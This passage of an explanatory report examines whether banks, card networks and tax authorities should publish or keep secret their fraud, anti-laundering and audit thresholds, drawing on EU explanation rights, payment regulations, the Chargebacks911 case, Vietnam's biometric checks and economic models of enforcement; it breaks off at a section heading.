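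Companies may have less protection than individuals. The law firm TLT points out that a provider and a corporate customer can agree that the new requirements will not apply. If banks put such an agreement in their standard terms, a company that runs a restaurant might give up its right to an explanation without noticing.

Finally, tipping off is still an offence under the new regime. If a bank closes an account because it has reported the customer to the authorities, it can't say so where this would be likely to harm an investigation. The regulations will therefore help most with closures that have nothing to do with laundering, such as those based on a missing document or a change in the bank's business. But if banks explain nearly every closure in detail, a customer who receives a vague letter may suspect that the bank has reported her. Banks could avoid this by sending everyone vague letters,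 but that would defeat the purpose of the new rules.

### Explaining automated decisions in Europe

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated them a poor risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system actually used the data to reach its result.

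The court held that giving out a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If someone refused credit learns that she would have passed with a slightly higher income, she can wait for a pay rise, and the lender loses nothing by telling her.

The same kind of explanation would be dangerous in anti-money-laundering controls. Telling a customer which smaller deposits the bank would have ignored might help an honest one find an error in the bank's records, but it could also help a launderer plan deposits that avoid its alerts. A right to explanation that works well for credit therefore can't simply be applied to a bank's monitoring system. The bank could more safely tell customers which facts it relied on, such as their occupation or the name of a business partner, so that they could correct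 any errors.

Many people flagged by a bank would not have this right anyway, because it applies only to fully automated decisions and bank staff usually review an alert before acting on it. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act gives a further right to explanation, which can cover decisions in which a person takes part. That right applies to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring but not financial fraud detection. Someone refused a credit card may therefore be able to demand an explanation that a customer with a frozen account cannot.

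Under *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) of the new EU anti-money-laundering regulation, a bank may use AI to help decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but a person must play a meaningful part in the decision. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

The effect of that exception depends on how courts read it. On a narrow reading, the bank may conceal the report but must still explain why it closed the account. On a broad reading, it need not explain any closure connected with a report, and customers would lose the right to an explanation in the cases where a mistake could hurt them most. The narrow reading seems more faithful to the article's purpose, since the bank could describe its concerns about the account without saying whether it had reported them. In practice, though, a detailed enough explanation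 would often reveal the suspicion.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why it was made. This is true of customers acting alone, but someone else can examine the reasons on their behalf.

### Independent inspection instead of publication

The Court of Justice applied this idea to trade secrets in C-203/22. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. German courts had earlier protected companies much more. CIPL (2024), a privacy research group, describes a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice excluded credit-scoring systems from a customer's right of access, partly because the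 formulas were trade secrets.

The preamble to the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation says that governments may stop customers from seeing anything related to a suspicion report. A customer who thinks a bank has mishandled her data can instead ask a data protection authority to check whether the bank used it lawfully. The authority may tell her that it has made all the necessary checks and whether the use was lawful, without revealing whether a report exists.

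A finding that the bank broke no data protection rule may not comfort the customer much, because a bank can lawfully suspect an innocent person. But the authority might discover mistakes that the customer could never have found herself, such as the bank mixing up two customers with the same name or keeping information it should have deleted.

Financial supervisors can look at the system as a whole. FATF says they should have the power to inspect institutions and demand any information relevant to their compliance, which would include an alert threshold. A supervisor that rebuilt banks' monitoring rules, as Hong Kong's did, could also compare how often those rules wrongly flagged different groups of customers. An individual customer could not make that comparison, even with a full explanation of her own case.

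An ombudsman, by contrast, can hear from the customer, ask the bank about a particular closure and order it to put things right, but sees only the cases customers bring. Customers complain about closed accounts because they notice them, but hardly anyone complains about a report the bank made without telling them. A supervisor could fill this gap by regularly checking a random sample of reports and closures to see whether the evidence justified each one.

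Inspection works only if the inspector is competent and the bank is honest about its settings, which U.S. Bank was not. A supervisor may also care more about the launderers a bank misses than about the honest customers it turns away, because a missed launderer is more likely to cause a public scandal than a wrongly closed account.

Supervisors could reduce that imbalance by publishing totals. For each large bank, they could report how many accounts it closed over suspected financial crime, how many closures in a random sample were justified by the evidence, and how the results differed between groups of customers. The totals would have to be large enough that nobody could recognise an individual case. They would let outsiders see how often banks made mistakes without revealing alert thresholds or whether a bank had reported a particular customer.

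## Published and secret limits in card and account payments

A bank can review a transfer for money laundering without the customer noticing, but a shop needs to know within seconds whether a card payment will go through. When a website rejected the restaurant owner's card while she was buying tableware, any of several companies could have made the decision. Each applies its own limits, some of which are public.

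### From the shop to the card issuer

When she clicked "pay", the shop's payment processor sent her card details and the price to the shop's bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passed the request through a card network such as Visa to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer's answer came back along the same route. If the issuer had approved the payment, the money would have moved later, when the payment settled.

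The shop or its processor can block a payment before the request reaches the card network, perhaps because someone has just tried several cards from the same computer. The network handles payments from many banks and can send the issuer a fraud score. The issuer, which knows the customer's balance and spending history, makes the final decision.

Velocity limits can apply at any of these points. One might cover the number of payments on a card in an hour, and another the total spent in a day. They catch thieves because a thief usually wants to spend as much as possible before the cardholder notices. A limit only on the size of each payment would miss five $60 purchases in twenty minutes, whereas a velocity limit could stop them. It could also stop a restaurant owner buying plates from one shop and glasses from another.

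A fraud score can avoid some of these mistakes by taking more facts into account. The European Union's technical standards on payment security let a bank skip extra proof of identity for certain online payments, but only after it considers facts such as the customer's past spending, where she and the seller are, and whether the payment is unusual for her. The bank combines these facts into a score for each payment. It must ask for the extra proof if it detects malware or an abnormal location.

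The standards do not say how to weigh these facts, so each bank's scoring remains secret. Regulators check the results instead. A bank calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent payments of a given type over 90 days by the value of all its payments of that type, then compares the rate with a published maximum. If the rate exceeds the maximum for two quarters in a row, the bank must stop using the exemption for payments in that range of amounts. It must also show the authorities how it calculates the rate if they ask.

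Issuers and networks keep most of their velocity limits secret because a thief who knew the limits could spend right up to them with a stolen card. A published list would also soon be out of date, since an issuer may change its rules whenever a new kind of fraud appears and apply different ones to different customers. Both reasons are plausible, but there appears to be no public study of how much fraud this secrecy prevents.

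### What US banks must tell account holders

Regulation E, which also covers debit card payments, requires US banks to disclose transfer limits but allows them to withhold some details for security. It is unclear how much a bank can withhold under this exception, in section 1005.7(b)(4). The official commentary gives the example of a $100 daily limit on cash withdrawals that may lapse when the machines are offline. A contributor to BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, takes this to mean that the bank would tell customers about the $100 limit but not that it may lapse. However, the commentary also lets the bank disclose "that daily withdrawal limitations apply", which could mean it need not give the figure. The first reading fits better with the commentary's general rule of detailed disclosure.

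The regulation applies less clearly to fraud scores than to fixed limits. A rule against more than ten payments a day is clearly a limit on frequency, but a score that leads the bank to refuse a customer's tenth payment as unusual may not be, since the same customer could make twenty on another day. A bank that replaces fixed velocity limits with scores may therefore have less to disclose.

Banks must also give customers at least 21 days' written notice before making a limit stricter, according to the requirement that Witmer, a compliance specialist, quotes. Regulation E waives this notice when a bank has to act immediately to protect an account or the payment system, such as during a sudden wave of fraud.

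### Contactless and small online payments

Some payment limits are printed in law. European banks must normally carry out strong customer authentication, which usually means asking for a PIN in a shop or for approval in a banking app online. They can skip this for small payments, within these limits:

| Type of payment | Largest single payment | Total since last authentication | Number since last authentication |
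|---|---|---|---|
| EU, contactless | €50 | €150 | Five |
| EU, online | €30 | €100 | Five |
| UK, contactless, until 18 March 2026 | £100 | £300 | Five |
| UK, online | £25 | £85 | Five |

The limits in the last two columns work like velocity limits, except that the count restarts when the customer proves her identity rather than at the end of each day.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to write and interpret these standards, explains in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a bank has to apply only one of the two limits, either the total spent or the number of payments. The choice affects how often customers must enter a PIN. Someone who buys a €4 coffee every morning will need her PIN after five coffees if her bank counts payments, but only after more than thirty if it adds up the money. Someone who spends €45 at a time could make five payments, worth €225, with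 a bank that counts payments, but only three under the €150 limit.

The bank may also ask for a PIN before the customer reaches either limit if its fraud controls require one. A European customer can therefore look up the most she can spend without a PIN, but not the amount at which her bank will ask for one on a particular day.

A thief would gain little from looking up these limits. With a stolen card and no PIN, he could make at most five payments of €50, or €250 in total, if the card's bank counts payments. Keeping the limits secret might reduce that loss a little, but customers would not know when to expect a request for their PIN.

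### The UK drops its fixed contactless limit

On 19 March 2026 the UK removed all three contactless limits from its rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, replaced them with a single condition in its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). A bank may now accept a contactless payment without authentication if it identifies the payment as low risk. The limits on small online payments, in the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, remain.

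In *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, the FCA said it wanted banks to be able to respond to inflation, new technology and what customers want. A limit written into the rules can become outdated, as the $10,000 cash threshold has, and changing it takes a formal decision by the authorities, which is much slower than a bank changing its own limit.

Contactless limits remained public after the reform. A bank that changes its limit must tell customers clearly, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that the bank should also take reasonable steps to help them understand the effects. Most banks told the FCA that they would probably keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, and Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reported that they had held off making changes when the rule took effect, so most British customers have probably noticed no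 difference.

Outsiders can no longer check a bank against a number in the rules. They would need to know how the bank defines low risk, which it has good reason to keep secret. The FCA's guidance relies partly on results instead. A significant rise in fraud could indicate that a bank is letting through payments that don't qualify (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

The FCA also encourages banks to let customers set their own contactless limits. A customer who chooses a £30 limit knows what it is, but a thief who finds her card does not. This combines the main advantages of publication and secrecy, but only for customers who set a limit.

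### Thresholds for merchants

Card networks are more open about the limits they apply to merchants. A customer who believes a charge is fraudulent or unfair can dispute it with her card issuer, which may take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. A merchant with many chargebacks may be careless or dishonest, so the networks intervene when its chargeback rate reaches a published limit.

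Visa (2025) uses a monthly ratio for payments made without the card present, such as online purchases. It adds the number of payments reported as fraud to the number disputed, and divides the total by the number of settled payments. In the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa originally classed a merchant as excessive if the ratio was at least 2.2 percent and fraud reports and disputes totaled at least 1,500 in the month. It announced that the ratio threshold would fall to 1.5 percent on 1 April 2026, and the payment processor Checkout.com lists the lower figure in *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*.

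Suppose an online shop settles 100,000 payments in a month and has 1,800 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 1.8 percent. That ratio was under Visa's limit in March 2026 but over it in April. Because Visa published the change, the shop had months to find out which products were causing complaints. With a secret threshold, it might have learned of the problem only when its acquirer threatened to close its account.

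The minimum count spares small merchants, for whom a few disputes could produce a high ratio. But a shop with 1,400 fraud reports and disputes out of 10,000 payments would not meet the merchant test either, despite its 14 percent ratio. Visa partly covers this gap by setting stricter limits for acquirers. It classes an acquirer as excessive if the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.7 percent, which gives the acquirer a reason to act on such a shop even if Visa does not flag it.

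Mastercard charges merchants more the more months they exceed its fraud thresholds. *Network Monitoring Programs*, a guide from the payment processor TabaPay, lists no charge for the first month, 500 dollars or euros for the second, and 100,000 from the nineteenth month. This schedule gives honest merchants time to fix the problem cheaply, but it also gives dishonest ones a growing incentive to make their figures look better.

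### How small sales can lower a dispute ratio

A merchant can lower its dispute ratio by cutting disputes or adding sales. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Chargebacks911 of helping merchants add artificial sales. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023), filed jointly with Florida's attorney general, alleges that from 2013 to 2019 the company used prepaid gift cards to run tiny payments, such as $1.95, through its clients' accounts. The company presented this as a marketing promotion, but few consumers claimed the credit it offered them.

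At the time, Visa's thresholds included 100 chargebacks in a month combined with a chargeback ratio of 0.9 percent. The table shows what happens to an invented merchant with an average sale of $80 when somebody adds 4,000 payments of $2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sales | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Number of chargebacks | 120 | 120 |
| Chargebacks divided by sales | 1.20% | 0.86% |
| Disputed money divided by all money taken | 1.20% | 1.19% |

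The merchant has as many complaints as before, but its ratio is now below the threshold. It still has more than 100 chargebacks, but that doesn't matter because Visa required a merchant to exceed both thresholds.

The last row suggests that a ratio based on the amount of money would be a better measure than one based on the number of payments, because many small sales would barely change it. The EU calculates banks' fraud rates this way. But a merchant that cheats thousands of people out of $2 each would look harmless if it also sold a few expensive products honestly. A network could calculate both ratios and investigate merchants for which they differ widely.

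Publishing the threshold made the alleged scheme cheaper. Chargebacks911 typically charged $1 to $2 for each artificial payment, so clients did not want to buy more than they needed. The complaint quotes an email in which the chief executive told a client that it needed 6,775 payments to reach a target ratio of 2.75 percent. If the threshold had been secret, the client could still have lowered its ratio, but it would not have known how many payments were enough.

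Other emails suggest that the company also worried about controls it could not look up. The chief executive feared that one client's pattern of small payments would alert the client's acquirer. Merchants knew from the published ratio what they had to achieve, but they had some reason to fear that the acquirers' own monitoring would catch them cheating. That monitoring evidently missed a great deal, because the complaint alleges more than four million artificial payments for more than 30 merchants.

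The case was settled, so the claims remain allegations, as Payments Dive notes. The order would bar the company from using such techniques to help clients evade fraud monitoring, according to Finextra, and the defendants had to pay Florida $150,000 in penalties and legal costs. According to the complaint, the company earned more than $6 million from the service. Chargebacks911 said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

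Honest merchants can also lower their ratios by describing products clearly and answering complaints quickly, and they are more likely to make the effort if they know Visa's threshold. Visa encourages this by excluding disputes that merchants resolve early through approved services. The weakness in this case lay mainly in a formula that gave a $2 payment as much weight as an $80 one, so the case doesn't show that Visa should hide its threshold.

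### Vietnam's biometric check

Vietnam provides some before-and-after evidence on a published limit meant to reduce fraud. Since 1 July 2024, individual customers have had to pass a biometric check, such as a face scan, to send more than 10 million dong (about $400) in one online transfer or more than 20 million dong in a day. The central bank chose a limit that would not affect most people, since about 90 percent of online transfers were below 10 million dong, according to VietnamPlus' *Transferring 10 million VND may require biometric authentication*.

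After the check was introduced, fraud cases halved to 700 and the number of accounts linked to fraud fell by 72 percent to 682, according to a central bank official quoted by VietNamNet (2024). Customers still made more than 25 million transactions a day, about as many as before, so the check does not seem to have deterred many people.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. They compare August 2024 with the average for January to July, according to Viet Nam News' *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign*. One month is a short test, and the earlier average includes July, when the check was already in force. There was also no comparison group without the check, so other anti-fraud measures could have caused part of the fall.

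Even if the new rule caused the entire fall in cases and suspicious accounts, the threshold may not have caused most of it. To carry out the check, banks had to match account holders' faces or fingerprints to their identity cards, and they had collected the data for about 38 million accounts by mid-September 2024. Criminals often receive stolen money in accounts they have rented or bought from other people, and these became harder to use. That would explain why the number of suspicious accounts fell more sharply than the number of cases.

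The totals also don't show whether criminals moved to smaller transfers. The central bank doesn't appear to have published fraud losses by size of transfer, which could show this. The daily limit would stop a thief making smaller transfers from taking more than 20 million dong a day from an account without passing the check.

There are clearer signs that fraud moved to other kinds of account. In September 2025 the authorities were tightening the rules to stop scammers from switching to corporate accounts, as Van Giang and Le Thanh (2025), in *Vietnamese banks block 300,000 suspicious transactions worth $57mn in fraud crackdown*, reported. By July 2026 the check also applied to transfers of 50 million dong by newly founded companies, according to Thanh Xuân (2026), in *Doanh nghiệp mới chuyển 50 triệu phải sinh trắc học*. The central bank now applies its original figures to software as well.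 Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026) reports that it treats AI-automated payments by individuals as high-risk above 10 million dong each or 20 million a day. (The headline has a zero too many, since 10 million dong is about $380.)

A different Vietnamese threshold shows that people may split payments for innocent reasons. Transfers of 500 million dong or more must go through a slower interbank system, so some banks offered to split them automatically into smaller, faster ones. Several banks suspended this feature in 2026 after an instruction from the central bank, Index.vn reports. Customers may still split a large payment as long as they pass a biometric check for every part. Transfers just below 500 million dong would therefore probably come more often from customers who want faster transfers than from criminals.

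### Warnings and waiting periods

A biometric check stops a thief who has taken over someone's account, but not a scammer who persuades the owner to send the money herself, because the owner will pass the check. Vietnam's central bank therefore also keeps a list of suspicious accounts, and banks warn customers who are about to pay one of them. By April 2026 more than 3.7 million customers had received a warning, and about a third had paused or cancelled the payment. Some of the cancelled payments may have been legitimate, so their total value may overstate the losses prevented.

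A bank that suspected a customer of money laundering could not warn her in this way. But in a scam the customer is usually the victim, so telling her about the suspicion may be the best way to protect her.

Other controls give customers time to think. The State Bank of Vietnam wants customers to be able to choose a transfer limit and a waiting period, and says that India, the UK, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan already delay some risky transfers or take similar measures. Singapore's banks also hold certain transfers that would rapidly drain an account.

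A bank can publish the rule for a hold of this kind without setting the same limit for every customer. For example, it could announce that it will delay any transfer of more than half a customer's balance. The limit would be $1,000 for a customer with $2,000 and $50,000 for one with $100,000. A scammer who didn't know the victim's balance could not work out which payments would trigger the delay. However, the scammer could ask the victim for the balance, or look it up with access to the account. No published fraud figures appear to separate the effect of such holds from that of other measures.

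Banks in the EU may soon have a stronger reason to introduce them. A new Payment Services Regulation would make banks refund customers who fall for fraudsters posing as their bank, within 15 business days and under certain conditions, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The EU's member states adopted it unanimously in October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), and the European Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December. Banks that must refund victims will probably delay or refuse more payments, including some legitimate ones.

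### What a refusal reveals

In principle, each approved or refused payment can halve the range in which a fixed limit could lie, so ten payments could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. A fixed checkout limit is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long if people can test it freely.

Issuers can protect a secret limit by varying it between customers, shops and times of day, or even at random, so that someone who tests the limit one day learns little about what it will be the next. This also makes it harder for customers to plan. A restaurant owner who needs a $3,000 oven wants to know before she reaches the till whether her card will work.

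Delaying the answer also helps, because someone trying to find a secret limit learns slowly if each reply takes a day. An online shop can accept an order and finish its checks before sending the goods, but a café can't, because it hands over the food right away.

The most direct defence is to restrict repeated attempts. Criminals sometimes send large numbers of small payment requests to find out which card details are valid, which Visa calls enumeration. Visa expects acquirers to step in before these requests reach both 300,000 in a month and 20 percent of a merchant's payment requests. It counts refused requests as well as approved ones, because most guesses are refused.

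Under EBA guidance, the five-payment contactless limit counts only payments that went through. This is fairer to a customer whose card reader fails twice, but it does nothing to stop repeated failed attempts. To prevent guessing, an issuer needs a separate limit on failed attempts, but setting it too low will block honest people who mistype their details.

An issuer can also reduce its need for secrecy by asking for proof of identity instead of refusing the payment. The restaurant owner could then have entered a code and bought her tableware. A thief who is asked for a PIN at €50 learns the limit, but he still can't make a larger payment without the PIN, and the cumulative limit soon stops his smaller ones.

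## When publishing a limit deters and when it invites evasion

Publishing a limit can discourage people from breaking a rule, or show them how much they can get away with. Economists have studied whether to publish limits mostly by looking at speeding drivers and taxpayers rather than bank customers. Their answers depend on how often offenders are checked and what offenders can do with the information.

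### Announced and secret patrols

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used speeding to work out when authorities should announce what they will check. Drivers who know where the police are can speed everywhere else. But if there are few police and nobody knows where they are, drivers may decide the risk is small and speed on every road.

An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), sets out the calculation. A driver speeds on any mile where the gain exceeds the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting the police. Suppose speeding is worth 3 to him on each mile, the fine is 10, and each officer can watch one mile of a 100-mile road.

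With 20 officers in secret positions, the chance of a fine on any mile is 20 percent and the expected fine is 2. The driver gains 3 from each mile of speeding, so he speeds on all 100 miles. If the police announce their positions, he slows down on those 20 miles, where he would certainly be fined 10. With 40 officers in secret positions, the expected fine rises to 4 and he obeys the law everywhere. Announcing the positions would then be a mistake, because he would speed on the other 60 miles. The expected fine equals the gain at 30 officers, and above that number secrecy is the better policy.

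The police can also announce only part of what they know, for example that all 20 officers will be somewhere on a particular 66-mile stretch of road. The chance of a fine there is just over 30 percent, which is enough to make a driver obey the law along the whole stretch.

| Officers | Miles obeyed if positions are secret | Miles obeyed if positions are announced | Miles obeyed if only the stretch is announced |
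|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 66 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 (the whole road) |

Lazear gives a real example of this middle course. Before the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

The best choice also depends on whether the authorities want to prevent offences or catch offenders. Lazear shows this with a tax return of 100 items, each carrying 3 in tax, and a total charge of 10 for each item on which the authority finds cheating. If the authority secretly audits 20 items, the taxpayer cheats on everything and pays 200. If it announces which 20 it will audit, the taxpayer reports only those honestly and pays 60. In this example, secrecy brings in more than three times as much money but deters no cheating.

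Banks monitor for money laundering partly to give investigators information, so a secret alert threshold could be useful even if it deterred nobody. Catching offenders afterwards is less useful in fraud control, because by then a customer may have lost her savings.

### Concentrating checks on one group

In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010), Eeckhout, Persico and Todd applied similar reasoning to people instead of roads. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain the police would catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of a check and 50 people offend. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes go ahead. Crime halves with the same number of checks, and the police have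 not misled anyone.

Crackdowns help if light policing deters few people and heavy policing deters many. If the first few checks deter most people and each further check adds less, the police do better to treat everyone alike. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that in their model the police never need to divide people into more than two groups.

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory with speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders from 2000 to 2003, which covered 6.5 million vehicles and led to 206,146 tickets. The police announced which section of motorway they would check and during which six-hour period, but hid the radar machine so that drivers could not slow down beside it and then speed up again. They sometimes checked other sections without warning. The researchers estimated that the benefit of slightly more enforcement, measured in lives saved, was close to its cost. Their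 estimate does not compare this system with one in which every check was secret.

The theory assumes that offenders cannot easily move to the group that the police ignore, as would be true if the groups were defined by eye colour. But a launderer can change banks or take his cash out of the ZIP codes covered by one of FinCEN's border orders. *Less is More?* (Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2021) cites studies of fare dodging, restaurant hygiene and pollution in which compliance rose during announced inspections and fell at other times. If offenders can wait or move, a published crackdown may change only when and where they offend.

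### Splitting a sum to stay below a limit

Limits on transaction size need a different model from speed enforcement, because a launderer can split a large deposit into many small ones, while a driver cannot make a monitored stretch of road unmonitored.

An offender wants to move 100 units of money, and each transaction costs him 0.05 in time and fees. The bank flags any transaction above 6. If the bank publishes this limit, he makes transactions of exactly 6. He needs about 16.7 of them, at a total cost of 0.83. (He would really need 17, but fractions keep the arithmetic simple.)

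Now suppose that the limit is secret. He believes that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 10, and he would lose 5 if the bank flagged him. Larger transactions save him effort but are more likely to exceed the limit. If he makes every transaction the same size, s, his expected cost is:

0.05 × 100/s + 5 × (s − 2)/8

The first part is the cost of splitting the money and the second is the expected loss from a flag. The total is lowest when s is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. He then makes about 35 transactions, which cost him 1.77, and faces about a 10 percent chance of losing 5, which adds 0.52. His expected cost is 2.29, nearly three times as much as with the published limit.

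Secrecy stops only those offenders who expect to gain more than 0.83 but less than 2.29. Someone who expects to gain 20 will go ahead whether the limit is secret or published, and the bank will not catch him because all his transactions are far below its real limit of 6. He wastes some effort by staying so far below the limit, but the bank learns nothing. A launderer this cautious would also have escaped the Danish test for smurfing, which looked for transactions close to the threshold.

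The result depends on the cost of splitting the money. If each transaction cost more than about 0.32, he would do better to send all 100 units at once and lose 5 than to split them, even with a published limit of 6. Keeping the limit secret would then add nothing. Some cash couriers for laundering networks seem to be in this position, since they deposit large sums despite the currency transaction report (CTR).

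The model also assumes that the bank applies one fixed limit to each transaction separately, that the loss doesn't depend on how many transactions the bank flags, and, most importantly, that the offender learns nothing along the way.

### What happens when offenders learn

Crossing a checkout limit may lead only to a refused payment. Suppose a refusal costs the offender 0.10 instead of 5. He can then narrow the limit's possible range from 8 units to a quarter of a unit in five attempts, at a cost of no more than 0.75. If he then moves ten batches of 100 units, his average cost is about 0.91 per batch, barely more than if the bank had published the limit.

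He learns much less from a silent control. If his first batch went through at 2.83 and he could be sure nobody had flagged it, he would know that this size was safe, and the next batch would cost him 1.77. But a bank can file a suspicious activity report (SAR) without blocking a payment, so he can't be sure, and this uncertainty helps the bank more than keeping the threshold secret does on its own.

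A bank could also draw a new limit between 2 and 10 for every transaction, so that an offender could learn nothing about the next limit from past results. It could even publish the odds. An offender who made 35 transactions of 2.83 would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one flag. His cheapest option would be to make 50 transactions of 2, at a cost of 2.50.

| How the bank sets the limit | Offender's cheapest transaction size | His cost per batch |
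|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 6 and published | 6 | 0.83 |
| Fixed at 6 and secret, with no way to learn | 2.83 | 2.29 |
| Fixed at 6 and secret, but cheap to test | 6, once he has found it | About 0.91 over ten batches |
| Drawn afresh for each transaction, with published odds | 2 | 2.50 |

Random limits burden honest customers. A bank would never review an honest customer's payment of 4 under a fixed limit of 6, but would review it a quarter of the time under the random limit. The bank's workload would probably rise too, because small payments are usually more common than large ones. An offender could still safely make transactions of 2 unless the bank also checked a few of the smallest ones, as it would under Nershi's proposal for random screening.

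An audit can mislead taxpayers about their chance of being audited again. In the standard economic model of tax evasion, taxpayers already know the chance of an audit, so being audited teaches them nothing. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) explain that this changes when taxpayers are unsure of that chance. An audit may then convince them that another is likely, so they report more honestly. But laboratory experiments have also found a "bomb-crater effect", in which people report less income after an audit. The name comes from soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

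### Ecuador's $7,500 threshold

Lopez-Luzuriaga studied a threshold that Ecuador's government announced after people had filed their tax returns. For 2008, employees could deduct a little over $10,200 of spending on health care, food, clothing, housing and education from their taxable income. They had to keep their receipts but did not have to submit any details. On 1 June 2009, about two months after the filing deadline, the tax authority announced that anyone who had deducted more than $7,500 had to submit a form itemising the spending.

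The announcement did not change the deduction, and the authority never promised to leave smaller claims alone. Its decree allowed it to demand the form from people below the threshold. Because taxpayers could amend their returns, Lopez-Luzuriaga could compare two returns for the same year from each of 61,239 employees who amended. Both returns were filed after that year's income and spending were already in the past.

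| Original deduction | People | Average original deduction | Average change in deduction | Average change in reported tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 or less | 52,916 | $882 | Up $1,543 | Down $160 |
| More than $7,500 | 8,323 | $9,380 | Down $2,497 | Up $4 (not statistically significant) |

She argues that people had feared a large deduction would attract an audit, but did not know how large was too large. They then took the itemising threshold as a clue. Those below it concluded that they could safely claim more, and some above it that they had claimed too much.

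About half of the people above the threshold moved to $7,500 or less, cutting their deductions by $5,098 on average. The others stayed above it and changed their deductions by only about 1 percent. Some of those who moved may only have wanted to avoid the form, but that would not explain why many went far below $7,500, when stopping there would have been enough.

Lopez-Luzuriaga puts the overall fall in reported tax at $3.5 million, but her own averages imply a fall of about $8.4 million. The figures for people above the threshold are also odd. They cut their deductions by $2,497, which should have raised their tax by about $250 even at a 10 percent rate, but their tax hardly changed.

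### How much of the change did the threshold cause?

The people in the study chose to amend their returns. They earned an average of $14,434, compared with $5,035 for the 1.6 million employees who did not amend, so they had more tax to save. The study's average changes show how amenders responded to the announcement, not how the whole country did.

People also amend returns for ordinary reasons. Ecuador charged $30 for filing late, so some people filed an incomplete return on time and corrected it later. To allow for this, Lopez-Luzuriaga looked at about 50,900 people who amended their 2009 returns. They already knew about the threshold when they first filed, so they could not have learned of it between the two returns. They still raised their deductions by $1,127 on average.

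The difference between the two years is $416, so nearly three-quarters of the $1,543 increase would probably have happened without the announcement. The difference in reported tax is $37 per person, or about $2 million in total, and given the margin of error, the true difference could be zero. This comparison is a better guide to the threshold's effect than the larger figures are.

She did not make the same comparison for people above the threshold, so the fall of $2,497 is less reliable. Part of it could have come from sorting people by their original claims. If some people claim too much by mistake and others too little, those with unusually high first claims will tend to correct them downwards, and those with unusually low ones upwards, even without a threshold.

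Other evidence supports her explanation. The gap between the two years was larger for people with higher tax rates, who had more to gain from a bigger deduction. The share of people who claimed about as much as they could use without crossing the threshold rose from 37 to 56 percent between the original and amended returns. People who had already claimed something also raised their claims, so publicity reminding people that the deduction existed can explain at most part of the increase.

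The announcement therefore probably encouraged some people to claim more, but by hundreds of dollars rather than thousands. Weak enforcement may have contributed, since only 49.5 percent of the people who had to submit the new form did so. An authority that publishes a reporting threshold can reduce the risk by making clear that it also checks below the threshold. FinCEN's pamphlet for bank customers does this by warning them about structuring.

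### Italy's thresholds for small businesses

Italy published a different kind of threshold and seems to have collected more tax. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) uses more than 26 million files from small businesses and self-employed people between 2007 and 2016. Before each filing season, the tax agency gave businesses software that used their details to predict their revenue. A business that declared at least the predicted amount was exempt from some audits.

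From 2011, the government gradually extended the protection for businesses that met their thresholds and promised to pay more attention to those that didn't. Businesses below their thresholds declared more, while those above them declared less than they otherwise would have. The gains were larger than the losses, and over six years reported revenue rose by about 12 percent and gross profits by 16.2 percent in the sectors the reform covered.

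The thresholds were public both before and after the reform, so these figures do not directly compare publication with secrecy. Di Gregorio and colleagues use a mathematical model to make that comparison, and it suggests that the published thresholds worked better than a secret rule. An earlier draft, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), used a different model and estimated that businesses declared 6.3 to 7.7 percent more revenue than they would have with secret thresholds. Both models assume that businesses facing a secret threshold would expect the same audit risk whatever they declared. If businesses feared that a low declaration would make an audit more likely, secrecy would work better than the models suggest.

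To avoid an audit, an Italian business had to declare more income, whereas an Ecuadorian employee could claim a larger deduction and still avoid the form. The Italian thresholds were also tailored to each business, so a large firm could not escape an audit by meeting a target meant for a small one.

The $10,000 cash threshold is closer to Ecuador's case than to Italy's, because a customer avoids the report by giving the authorities less information. To copy Italy, a bank would have to reward customers for disclosing more. For example, it could promise a restaurant fewer questions about large deposits if the restaurant shared its till records. A launderer could forge the records, but that would take more work than splitting a deposit.

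### When people fear unknown odds

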